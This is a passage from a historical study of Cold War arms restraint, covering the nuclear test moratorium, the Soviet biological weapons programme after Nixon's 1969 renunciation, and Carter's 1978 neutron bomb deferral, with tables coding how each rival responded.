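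Sakharov had argued earlier that the Soviet Union could manage without tests. In a memoir passage apparently about 1958, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he recalled proposing that designers use more calculation and build devices that could enter service untested. He was a critic of testing by then, but he knew the Soviet programme from the inside, so his doubts about the value of testing deserve some weight.

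These judgments were mostly made at the time, and the full Soviet weapons record might show a larger gain. On present evidence, the moratorium was clearly reversed, but it is doubtful that the Soviet Union exploited it. The Soviet Union benefited from the American delay, but it is not clear whether it used the halt to get ahead or caught up after the halt ended.

### The six points applied

The checklist explains why two governments could both stop testing without either becoming much more confident in the other.

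| What to record | Soviet halt | American halt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the actor | Put off tests of antimissile warheads and other designs | Left the 1958 series unfinished and put off small battlefield weapons |
| Ease of copying | Easy, since it followed months of heavy testing | Easy for the same reason, and laboratory work went on |
| Visibility | Others could detect large explosions, but not small underground ones or most preparations | The same, though Washington said openly that it was free to resume |
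| Reversibility | First test two days after the announcement | First underground test within two weeks of the order |
| Rival's prior belief | Low: Eisenhower had treated a moratorium as publicity in 1954 | Probably low: Khrushchev accused the West of evading a halt since 1955 |
| Conflicting evidence | Tests in November 1958 and threats over Berlin | U-2 flights and the Pentagon's wish to test |

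The evidence for Khrushchev's prior belief is the weaker of the two, because he made the accusation after the American offer and had an interest in making the offer look insincere.

In June 1959 the Soviet leadership refused to give China a sample atomic bomb because the West might use the transfer as grounds for abandoning the test-ban talks, according to a letter in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1959). Moscow may have had other reasons to refuse. If the refusal was partly about the test ban, it was the Soviet Union's largest concession to the talks and is better evidence of serious intent than the halt in testing. The letter was secret, so the refusal could not have changed any minds in Washington.

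American doubts also rested partly on a mistake. In late 1958 and 1959, new data seemed to show that the Geneva experts had understated how hard it was to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that this conclusion was wrong, but it strengthened the case of those who thought the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught.

### When to stop observing a case

The label for this episode depends on the date at which a historian stops looking.

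| Observation ends | What had happened | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | The Soviet Union had stopped and the West had not | Ignored, disbelieved |
| December 1960 | None of the three had tested for two years | Matched, disbelieved |
| December 1961 | Both superpowers were testing again | Reversed, disbelieved |
| August 1963 | A treaty banned all but underground tests | Reversed, then followed by a narrower negotiated limit |

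At the end of 1960, the moratorium had lasted at least 25 months, but nobody could know how long it would last in total. Statisticians call such a case censored. A writer could have cited it in good faith as an example of successful restraint, but it would have been a mistake to record it as a success when it had only not been broken yet. The moratorium ended after about 34 months.

The treaty creates a harder problem, because it had some connection with the moratorium. The three-way talks began with the halt, and the United States first proposed a ban limited to certain environments in 1959. But Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, attributes the treaty mainly to later events. The Cuban missile crisis persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had failed, and both superpowers wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kennedy's initiative of June 1963 also helped. A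 historian who credits the treaty to the moratorium has to show that these causes would not have been enough without it.

Because the treaty still allowed underground tests, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could tell the Senate that it might increase the American lead, since the United States was better at underground testing. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the same month the three governments signed the treaty. The superpowers held back weapons development less after 1963 than they had in 1960, during the moratorium.

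One remedy is to fix the period of observation before looking at the outcome. Suppose every episode is judged three years and five years after it began. The Soviet halt, which began on 31 March 1958, would count as matched at three years, since only France was testing in March 1961. It would count as reversed at five years, because the treaty was still four months away. A six-year period would include the treaty. No single length is correct, so a fair record should give the state of the case at several fixed dates and list every change in between.

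The Soviet halts between 1958 and 1961 are better counted as two cases than one. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958 and resumed that autumn under a condition it had announced. The three-way halt that followed had different members and, from August 1959, a different Soviet promise. The first halt lasted about six months and the West ignored it, while the second lasted nearly three years and the West matched it. The Soviet Union reversed both. Counting them as one case gives a single reversal after more than three years and leaves out the first halt's failure to stop Western tests.

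## Restraint met by a secret programme: biological weapons after 1969

During the test moratorium, each superpower could detect the other's large explosions from abroad, but a laboratory that grows anthrax for bombs produces no such signal. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly built a far larger programme, and about twenty years passed before a defector exposed it.

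### What Nixon gave up

When Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" in November 1969, he ended offensive research but kept research on defences. For chemical weapons, he promised only not to use them first.

The programme Nixon ended was a working one. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American effort, says it had finally "reached fruition" after 25 years. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had seen part of it in 1963, when an Army colonel showed him round Fort Detrick, the centre of the work. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a Statecraft interview from when he was 94, Meselson remembered a building about seven storeys high with fake windows. The colonel told him that it held a 10,000-gallon reactor for making anthrax spores, and that the spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

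Meselson thought the low price of biological weapons was the best reason to get rid of them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it was better off if weapons that powerful stayed expensive. He made this argument to Henry Kissinger, a friend from Harvard who had become Nixon's national security adviser. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

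The United States had spent a great deal on biological weapons but expected little future benefit from them, so destroying them was a weaker signal than the past spending suggests.

The decision on toxins, poisons that living things produce and that chemists can sometimes copy, points the same way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them and the State Department wanted to give them up. As a compromise, Kissinger's paper recommended that the United States renounce toxins made by organisms but keep the right to those made by chemists. In February 1970 Nixon renounced them all. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only one passage of his memo had mattered to the president. The passage concerned Nixon's credibility and repeated a newspaper editorial's question about how he could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Kissinger added, in cruder words, that nobody cared about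 toxins anyway. The story is second-hand, but it suggests that Nixon wanted to look consistent and thought he was giving up little.

The Army destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters, according to Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the Soviet programme with Milton Leitenberg. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the destruction continued into 1972. Nixon ordered Fort Detrick to take up cancer research.

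### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had also ended its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had always negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed separating them until 1971, when it reversed its position and settled the final text with the United States.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Leitenberg reports that the two superpowers removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. This made cheating easier, because no inspector could visit a suspicious plant and an institute that altered dangerous microbes could say it was only doing research.

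The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Leitenberg counts the Soviet programme as illegal from 1975, but Zilinskas thinks Moscow was already violating the main provisions when it signed. On either view the label "reversed" does not fit, because the Soviet Union never held back.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and had stalled by the late 1960s. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology had also suffered under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in the programme, said it was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it.

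Instead, the Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. A top-secret edict that year gave military biotechnology high priority and set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but answered to a new directorate of the General Staff. The cover was plausible because the country already had a large industry growing microbes for drugs and dietary supplements. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so civilian institutes could take up the same techniques.

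Biopreparat was one of the programme's four main parts. The others were laboratories and plants under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, and a large testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind.

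Soviet scientists tried to produce microbes that would resist antibiotics, get past vaccines or escape detection. Zilinskas reports that this work was classified more highly than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal.

### How it came out

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas, his co-author on the longer history, puts it in March.

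The American and British ambassadors in Moscow then delivered a joint protest, probably on 14 May 1990. The National Security Archive gives that date and has posted a Soviet deputy foreign minister's notes of the meeting, but Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March.

The Politburo had been discussing the programme, under the heading "Special Problems", since November 1986. The proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, but the destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reported that the documents also record the leadership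 debating how to keep up the deception.

Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention. He promised to dismiss the officers responsible but did not. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military sites, but its negotiators stalled over the arrangements, and the talks ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia again claimed that all the work had been defensive.

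### Why the Soviet Union expanded

With the Soviet files still closed, every explanation rests on interviews, later documents and timing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | A secret Soviet decree reviews the American chemical and biological programme and orders matching preparations |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons; American agencies afterwards send Moscow false reports that the work continues |
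| 1970 or early 1971 | The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov urges the Central Committee to use the new biology for weapons |
| Mid-1971 | The false American reports stop |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Both superpowers sign the convention |
| August 1972 | Soviet officials visit former American weapons laboratories |
| January 1973 | Soviet leaders intensify the work |

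The easiest explanation to document is that the Soviets did not believe the American renunciation. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing germ weapons. The KGB usually claimed that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work into universities and private companies. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led the visit of August 1972 and complained of its "superficiality".

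But that visit was about eight months after the Central Committee's decision, so it cannot have influenced the decision. A briefing meant to motivate weapons scientists is also weak evidence of what the leadership believed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American programme had ended, and may not have passed this on. Some of the generals probably did sincerely doubt that it had ended, but it is much less certain that the people who informed them doubted it too.

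They did have grounds for doubt, as the six points for judging a restraint episode show:

| What to record | The American renunciation |
|---|---|
| Cost to the actor | Large past spending, but little expected use in future |
| Ease of copying | Fairly easy: an insincere government could have destroyed its known stocks and moved the work elsewhere |
| Visibility | Reporters watched the destruction, but nobody could show that no hidden laboratory existed |
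| Reversibility | Conversion of the weapons laboratories slowed any return, though defensive research continued |
| Rival's prior belief | Probably low: the 1967 decree had described an extensive American effort |
| Conflicting evidence | False intelligence reports, and an article on "ethnic weapons" in an Army journal |

The public Soviet claims that America had used germ weapons, most famously in the Korean War, are not evidence of what the Soviets already believed, because the Soviet Union had fabricated them. The Army article is better evidence. In 1970 the journal of the US Army's Command and General Staff College led an issue with a discussion of engineered agents that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union such an article would nearly always have had official approval, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers assumed the American one did too.

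By contrast, a government can exploit a rival's restraint only if it believes the rival has stopped. The military attraction was obvious, since a secret programme would have given the Soviet Union weapons that its enemies did not know about and could not defend against. Zilinskas also cites a remark attributed to Brezhnev at a 1971 Politburo meeting, that communists must "string along with the capitalists for a while" as they built up their strength.

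That remark fits a general plan to deceive the West, but it does not mention biological weapons. The people who pressed for the expansion seem to have argued that the Americans were ahead, not that they had stopped. If the United States had kept its programme, Soviet generals would have had an even stronger case for enlarging theirs, so it is hard to argue that Nixon's decision caused the expansion by creating an opening. The leadership could still have exploited the treaty by signing it and letting other countries relax.

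Scientific lobbying explains the timing best. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good contacts in the West and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, could see that Soviet biology was falling behind. According to Pasechnik, he sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defence required using modern biotechnology in weapons, and modelled it on a physicist's earlier appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. Pasechnik never read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

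Several former scientists thought Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for biology. He reportedly said, though the remark may be apocryphal, that if scientists offered the Central Committee ten drugs nobody would support them, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since the 1950s and wanted to save it from colleagues who thought it useless.

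Almost all the former scientists named Ovchinnikov as the most influential supporter of the expansion. They saw more of what scientists did than of what generals did, so they may have exaggerated his part. Institutional momentum alone explains less of the expansion, since the army had thought of closing the programme. The existing programme did provide the laboratories, the staff and a general with a career at stake.

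Lobbying and disbelief also worked together. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened the Soviet officers who saw no need for germ weapons. If so, American restraint had begun to help the people in Moscow most likely to reciprocate. To win them over, Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had lied and had merely moved their work to companies and universities. No meeting minutes are available to confirm Zilinskas's reconstruction, but it explains more of the evidence than any single motive does.

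### False messages from the same government

American agencies had meanwhile been supplying Smirnov's side with false evidence. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. According to Leitenberg, other parts of the government did not know. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

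In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, identified one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. Garthoff pointed out that Soviet leaders stepped up their biological work in January 1973, around the time they received such reports. He saw a similar danger in a separate deception about nerve gas, which used an American sergeant named Cassidy, whom the FBI had put in the path of a Soviet naval attaché in 1959. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* relays an account of a conference at which Garthoff said that this operation may have spurred the Soviet Union to make deadlier chemical and biological agents.

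The January 1973 date does not help Garthoff's case much, because the Central Committee had approved the expansion more than a year before. But the false messages could have mattered more to that original decision than to the later one, since they ran from late 1969 to mid-1971, when Soviet officials were making up their minds.

Leitenberg interviewed former officials of the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, as well as senior scientists, and concluded that the deception had no effect on the decision to violate the convention. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, and the Central Committee papers that became available in 2006 do not mention it.

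Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they leave out is weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. Most of the interviews also took place long after the decision, with people who were probably not present when it was made. His book with Zilinskas, as Bangor Daily News described it, allowed more for the possibility that the false reports had an effect. On this evidence, the reports probably did not cause the expansion, though they may have made it harder to oppose.

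Whatever effect the reports had, they contradicted a true signal, the destruction of the American stocks. In the earlier example, closing a weapons plant raised a rival's belief in a government's sincerity from 30% to 56%. Suppose the destruction of the stocks had the same effect, and a trusted agent then reported that the work was continuing in secret. If the rival thought such a report eight times as likely if a secret programme existed than if it did not, its belief would fall to 14%, less than half of where it began. The numbers are invented, but intelligence services tend to give more weight to a stolen secret than to a public ceremony. A government that wants others to believe in its restraint has to know what false information its own deception operations are giving them.

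American officials may also have received a false report. Epstein (1982), in *Disinformation*, described two Soviet officials at the United Nations, code-named Fedora and Tophat, who passed information to the FBI. In 1969, as Nixon was weighing his decision, they reported that Moscow was about to begin a crash programme in chemical and biological weapons, and shortly after his announcement that Moscow had abandoned it. American officials concluded that the United States had kept its lead.

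Tophat was Polyakov. Epstein believed that the KGB controlled both men and had fed the FBI these reports. Later accounts, such as Blakemore's for the History channel, contradict him on Polyakov, whom they treat as one of America's most valuable spies. Polyakov could have passed on the reports in good faith, because very few Soviet officers knew about the germ programme. Epstein's evidence that the reports were false, Soviet equipment that Israel captured in 1973, also concerned chemical weapons. But if Epstein's account of the messages is right, Polyakov told Moscow that the Americans had not stopped and told Washington that the Soviets had.

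### Counting the convention as a success

The convention has a good reputation. The Nixon Foundation presents it as part of Nixon's legacy, and six of the ten works on AI discussed earlier name biological weapons among their cases. The reputation is partly deserved, because there is no sign that the United States reversed its decision, and the treaty remains in force.

In 1988, a historian recording the Soviet response to the American renunciation of biological weapons would have noted that the Soviet Union changed its position in 1971, that the two countries produced a joint treaty text, and that the treaty had been in force for thirteen years. On that evidence, the historian would honestly have labelled the response "matched".

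One large reason for doubt was the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. But an outbreak did not prove that there was a weapons plant, because anthrax also spreads naturally among livestock. It had killed 3,500 farm animals in the Soviet Union in 1960 alone. A careful historian could have marked the case as doubtful without changing its label.

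Judging every case at fixed dates reveals the shifts in the test moratorium but does not help here, because the public evidence supported the same answer three, five, ten and even nineteen years after Nixon's announcement. After Yeltsin's admission, the labels became "ignored" and "disbelieved". "Exploited" was also possible, but only the closed files could show whether it applied.

A historian listing cases of restraint in 1988 also needed to record how likely anyone was to have caught a violation. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is keeping its promise. If outsiders would have caught a cheat only 10% of the time, years without a scandal raise that estimate to just 53%. If inspectors would have caught a cheat 80% of the time, the estimate rises to 83%. Without inspectors, and with laboratories that passed for civilian ones, the chance of detection was low,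 so the Soviet Union's clean record before 1989 was very weak evidence that it was complying.

### What the programme gained

Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas what they thought the weapons were for, though none had the clearance to see the war plans. They said smallpox or plague could kill survivors in North America after a nuclear exchange, and other agents could destroy livestock and crops. Many named China as a target because of its large population. A disease that would not spread back across the border made more sense for a war there, and the programme prepared the Marburg virus for use as a weapon.

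Soviet forces could not have carried out much of this against the United States. Their delivery systems were spray tanks for medium bombers and small bomblets dropped from the air, and according to Leitenberg neither could reach any American state except Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. By 1990, after nearly two decades, the programme had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains rather than the engineered microbes that had justified the expansion.

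The weapons could have done enormous harm in Europe or China. Zilinskas writes that NATO countries were poorly prepared for them, which might have given the Soviet Union a real advantage in a long war. In peacetime the programme brought very little benefit. The weapons could not deter anyone because they were secret, and Moscow could not trade them in arms talks without admitting that it had broken the treaty. When Western leaders finally raised the subject in 1990, Gorbachev had to use up some of their trust in him by denying the programme.

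The clearest winners were Soviet biologists, who received laboratories and money on a scale that medicine alone would not have brought them.

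## Restraint that was conditional: the neutron bomb deferral of 1978

In April 1978 Carter put off production of the neutron bomb and announced that Soviet conduct would influence his final decision. Nixon, by contrast, had attached no condition when he gave up biological weapons.

The neutron bomb, officially the enhanced radiation warhead, is a small hydrogen weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation than as blast. NATO wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery in Western Europe, where it could kill Soviet tank crews while doing less damage to West German towns.

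### What Carter put off

Carter (1978), in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, deferred production of neutron weapons but ordered the Defense Department to keep modernising the Lance missile warhead and an 8-inch artillery weapon so that it could install the radiation components later. His final decision would depend on how much restraint the Soviet Union showed in "its conventional and nuclear arms programs and force deployments" that affected American and West European security.

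The condition covered almost everything the Soviet forces in Europe did or bought. Carter named no step that would satisfy him and set no date for deciding. That day he told a group of editors, in *Interview With the President* (1978), that he would not elaborate for a day or two because allied leaders were basing their responses on the exact text of his statement.

Other people soon gave different accounts of what he wanted:

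- American officials presented the decision as a challenge to Moscow to limit new weapons such as the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile, according to The Press' *Moscow* (1978).
- Tass said he was demanding cuts in "Russian defence facilities".
- A conservative American think tank reported a second condition in May, an explicit European promise to deploy the weapon (Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense*).
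- A newspaper report from the same month, *Brezhnev calls for cuts, but Bonn firm on N-bomb*, said Washington wanted the Soviet bloc to reduce its forces in Central Europe.

A Soviet leader who wanted to meet Carter's condition would have had trouble finding out what it was.

Some work on the weapon also continued. In October 1978 Washington announced that it would begin making components for neutron warheads, according to *Crucial time for S.A.L.T. in Moscow*, another newspaper report. Viola's dissertation *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (2015), based on declassified files, found that the government made these parts from 1978 to 1980 but did not assemble them. In March 1980 Carter told the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss that "we are still building the neutron bomb". Viola treats this as a discovery that production began under Carter, not Reagan. But the plan to make components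 was public, and the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* attacked it at the time.

### A signal or a way out

Gerald Ford's administration had approved the neutron bomb and presented it to NATO in 1976, but Carter first learned of it from a *Washington Post* article in June 1977. At first he leaned towards building it. On 21 July he wrote to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that it would help deter an attack, and he spent political capital to defeat a Senate attempt to remove its funding. Five days later he told the Italian prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, that using the weapon might set off an escalation to long-range nuclear weapons.

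He also needed West Germany's open cooperation, because NATO expected to use the warheads there. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's party was difficult to manage. Its secretary, Egon Bahr, called the neutron bomb a "perversion" that July, while German defence specialists liked its smaller blast. Schmidt did not want West Germany to be the only country on the European mainland to accept the weapon.

According to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, long negotiations with the Germans, Dutch and Danes led to initial plans to deploy the warheads in Germany in 1978. Some officials considered trading the weapon for a reduction in Soviet tanks. Carter's announcement then angered Schmidt, whose government had agreed to take the bomb. ADST's summary calls the decision an abrupt cancellation, but Carter announced a deferral.

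Four pieces of evidence in Viola's study bear on Carter's motives:

- In November 1977 David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, called production a political gesture. Its purpose was to counter the Soviet campaign against the weapon, so the message he had in mind for Moscow was firmness.
- In the spring of 1978 Carter wrote in his diary that he wanted to cancel the idea "without giving an image of weakness to our European allies", who, he thought, did not want the weapon anyway.
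- Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, proposed deferral as a compromise. He thought outright cancellation would concede too much to the Soviet campaign.
- On 2 August 1978, four months after the announcement, Carter told Brzezinski that he would be willing to produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed themselves to accepting it.

The condition in the August message was European consent, with no mention of Soviet restraint. Together with the diary entry, this suggests that Carter mostly wanted a way out of a problem with the allies, and that the demand on Moscow made his retreat less obvious. The journalist Richard Burt also thought Carter's view of the allies had mattered most, as he said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*.

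Viola disagrees, arguing that Carter deferred production because he had stopped believing in the weapon's military value, and that neither European resistance nor moral qualms, the two usual explanations, can account for the decision. The August message is evidence against this, because Carter would have had little reason to offer to deploy a weapon he saw no use for. Viola also writes that Carter's position changed as NATO partners resisted. A more likely explanation is that Carter's doubts made him unwilling to force the weapon on reluctant allies, though he would have gone ahead if they had asked for it.

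Carter probably meant his message to Moscow. Three days before the announcement, the press reported that he had decided against production, although most of his senior foreign policy advisers favored it, and that he hoped the Soviet Union would respond by holding back new nuclear weapons. But that hope may not have been his reason for the decision.

### How Moscow answered

The Soviet campaign against the weapon began well before the deferral. The Soviet-backed World Peace Council held a week of action in August 1977. One Soviet poster showed the outline of a vanished child beside an undamaged doll. Many people opposed the weapon without prompting from Moscow, including Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican who led the fight against funding it, and large numbers of people in the Netherlands.

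Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, proposed at the end of 1977 that both sides give up producing neutron weapons. He repeated the offer in a letter to Carter dated 5 January 1978, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1978). He warned that if America built the bomb, the Soviet Union would have to meet the challenge as it had when atomic weapons first appeared. The first English version from the Soviet side said Moscow would "respond in kind", a phrase missing from the Russian text, so the Americans could at first have taken the threat to be more specific than it was.

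Brezhnev's offer of mutual renunciation would have required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union. The neutron bomb was meant to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks, so NATO needed it much more than the Soviet Union did.

After the deferral, Tass dismissed Carter's move as a tactic, saying he had not renounced the weapon and wanted to create a climate in Western Europe that would let him deploy it later. This was propaganda, but the October decision to make components gave the claim some support.

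The Soviet leaders took the deferral more seriously in private. Brezhnev told the Politburo on 27 April that he had planned to give US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance advance notice of "our steps in response" to it, according to the minutes in the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Transcript, 27 April 1978*. Two days earlier, he had said publicly that the Soviet Union would not begin producing neutron weapons unless the United States did. At the Politburo meeting, he also complained that Carter constantly swung between wanting better relations and calling for more arms. He was therefore treating Carter as erratic, which is different from believing that the deferral was a trick.

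Brezhnev's pledge did not cover the weapons that worried NATO most. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20 before the deferral and continued afterwards. In 1981 Brezhnev was still offering to stop deploying it if NATO dropped its own plans for new missiles. In October 1978 The Economist's *Neutron bomb wait* reported that everyone was waiting for Carter either to abandon the neutron bomb or to reverse his decision for lack of a Russian response.

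The affair also made it harder for Carter to show restraint on other weapons. The National Security Archive lists the neutron bomb "fiasco" and a speech by Schmidt in October 1977 among the pressures on his administration to put new long-range missiles in Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy such missiles while offering arms talks.

Ronald Reagan ended the deferral in August 1981 by choosing to produce neutron weapons but keep them in storage, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* recounts. Brezhnev's pledge lapsed by its own terms.

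### The B-1 and the claim that Moscow always built

On 30 June 1977, less than a year before the neutron bomb deferral, Carter cancelled the B-1, a new long-range bomber. The Pentagon had already slowed the programme. Early that year Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, had recommended cutting the next purchase from eight aircraft to five, to save $280 million, and deferring full-scale development of the MX missile (Brown, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*).

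Carter cancelled the B-1 without setting any condition for Moscow. He also backed cruise missiles, which could do part of the bomber's job, so Soviet planners had little reason to think the cancellation reduced the American threat. Reagan revived the bomber in 1981.

Critics of such decisions often quote a remark attributed to Brown. His successor, Caspar Weinberger, repeated it to a Senate committee in January 1981 as "When we build they build. When we stop they build", according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Weinberger was asking for a larger budget, so he had a reason to want senators to believe it.

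The Soviet record partly supports this claim. The Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20 missiles regardless of what Carter did about the neutron bomb, and it expanded its biological weapons programme after Nixon ended the American one. Brown told Congress in January 1980 that the Soviet military effort was about 50% larger than the American one in 1979 (Christian Science Monitor's *Brown tells Congress why US needs new arms, and SALT*).

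The United States was still building up its forces. According to the Defense Department's official biography of Harold Brown, he accelerated the Trident submarine and continued converting older submarines to carry missiles with several warheads each. The administration also eventually backed the MX missile. Aftergood (2017) writes in *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* that Carter's government reversed a decline in defence spending and brought in stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. Soviet leaders saw a few weapons cancelled or postponed during a general build-up.

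The size of the two efforts is also difficult to compare. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* cautions that a country that devotes twice the share of its resources to the military does not necessarily spend twice as much in dollars. Even an accurate total would not show how the Soviet Union responded to American decisions, because a government can spend heavily every year and still spend less than it would have if its rival had built more.

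Suppose the Soviet Union would have deployed 60 missiles a year if America had built the neutron bomb, and 45 if it had not. Moscow "builds" in both cases, but American restraint cuts the rate by a quarter. Testing Brown's remark would require Soviet production plans from before and after each American decision. New missiles also take years to develop, so those deployed soon after the April 1978 deferral mostly reflected earlier decisions.

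In one counterexample, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in November 1958, within days of the Americans, and did not resume for nearly three years. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr 2009), a collection of documents, opens with Garthoff's later remark that in the 1970s each side's efforts to protect itself looked threatening to the other. If Garthoff is right, the Soviet Union built some of its weapons in response to American weapons that Carter had not cancelled.

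Brown's warning that Moscow did not match selective American cuts in the late 1970s is therefore fair, but it does not show that Moscow would have ignored a general halt, because Carter never tried one.

### Mixed-motive restraint

The neutron bomb belongs to an awkward category, mixed-motive restraint. A case falls into it if it meets two conditions:

- The actor had a reason unrelated to the rival that could explain the decision without any wish to send a signal.
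- The announcement left the rival unable to tell what the actor had given up or what it wanted in return.

Mixed motives are common, so the first condition alone would include too many cases. Nixon thought the weapons he was giving up had little use, but it was clear what he had renounced. The Soviet test halt of March 1958 was partly for publicity, but the decree clearly specified what would end it. The neutron bomb deferral meets both conditions. The B-1 cancellation meets only the first, because Carter was not asking Moscow for anything, so there was no unclear request to interpret. Moscow happened to see that restraint, but it should not count as a signal.

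The deferral arguably does not belong in a reference class of signals. If Carter would have put off the weapon anyway, deferring it was weak evidence of goodwill, and Moscow had little reason to respond. Counting it as a failure would then make clear signals that require sacrifice look less effective than they are, and so bias estimates of how rivals respond to a well-designed pause.

Excluding the deferral would rely on information that Moscow did not have. Carter's diary and his message to Brzezinski became public decades later, while Soviet leaders had to react to an official statement that linked an American weapon to their own conduct. Once archives open, almost any failed signal will turn out to have had domestic motives. If historians drop cases for that reason, failures will disappear from the record faster than successes, because fewer people have reason to question the motives behind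 a success.

The deferral should therefore stay in the class, marked as having a mixed motive and an unclear message, so that users can calculate the match rate with and without marked cases. Which other cases of this kind a class should admit depends on a general inclusion rule.

How the case is coded also depends on which Soviet conduct counts as a response. Brezhnev's pledge matched the deferral if only neutron weapons count, but Moscow ignored Carter's actual request, which was for restraint in Soviet arms programmes generally.

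| Treatment of the deferral | April 1979 | April 1981 | April 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included, judged on neutron weapons only | Matched, disbelieved | Matched, disbelieved | Reversed, disbelieved |
| Included, judged on Soviet arms programmes generally | Ignored, disbelieved | Ignored, disbelieved | Ignored, reversed, disbelieved |
| Excluded as a signal | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The claim that Moscow disbelieved the deferral rests mainly on Tass, since the Politburo minutes show more irritation with Carter than suspicion of a trick. Present evidence does not support the claim that Moscow exploited the deferral. The SS-20 programme was already under way, and nobody has shown that Moscow enlarged it because Carter held back.

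The broader reading is better because it uses the condition Carter set. A coder who recorded Brezhnev's pledge as a match would also be giving credit for a promise not to build a weapon the Soviet Union had little need for.

Whether the deferral counts as matched or ignored can noticeably change the match rate in a small class. If rivals matched three of nine other signals, the rate is 33%. Including the deferral raises it to 40% (four of ten) if it counts as matched and lowers it to 30% (three of ten) if it counts as ignored.

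The date of the reversal is also disputable. Reagan's 1981 order is the usual choice, but the government had announced production of the components in October 1978. A coder who counts making the parts as resuming would date the reversal to that announcement, about six months after Carter's statement.

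## Unilateral steps that the other side matched

Carter deferred the neutron bomb in one step, attached a vague demand and did little more to get a response. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood had recommended almost the opposite. He thought that distrust drives arms races, because each side sees whatever the other builds as a threat, and that one side could start to reverse this on its own. He called his strategy GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction.

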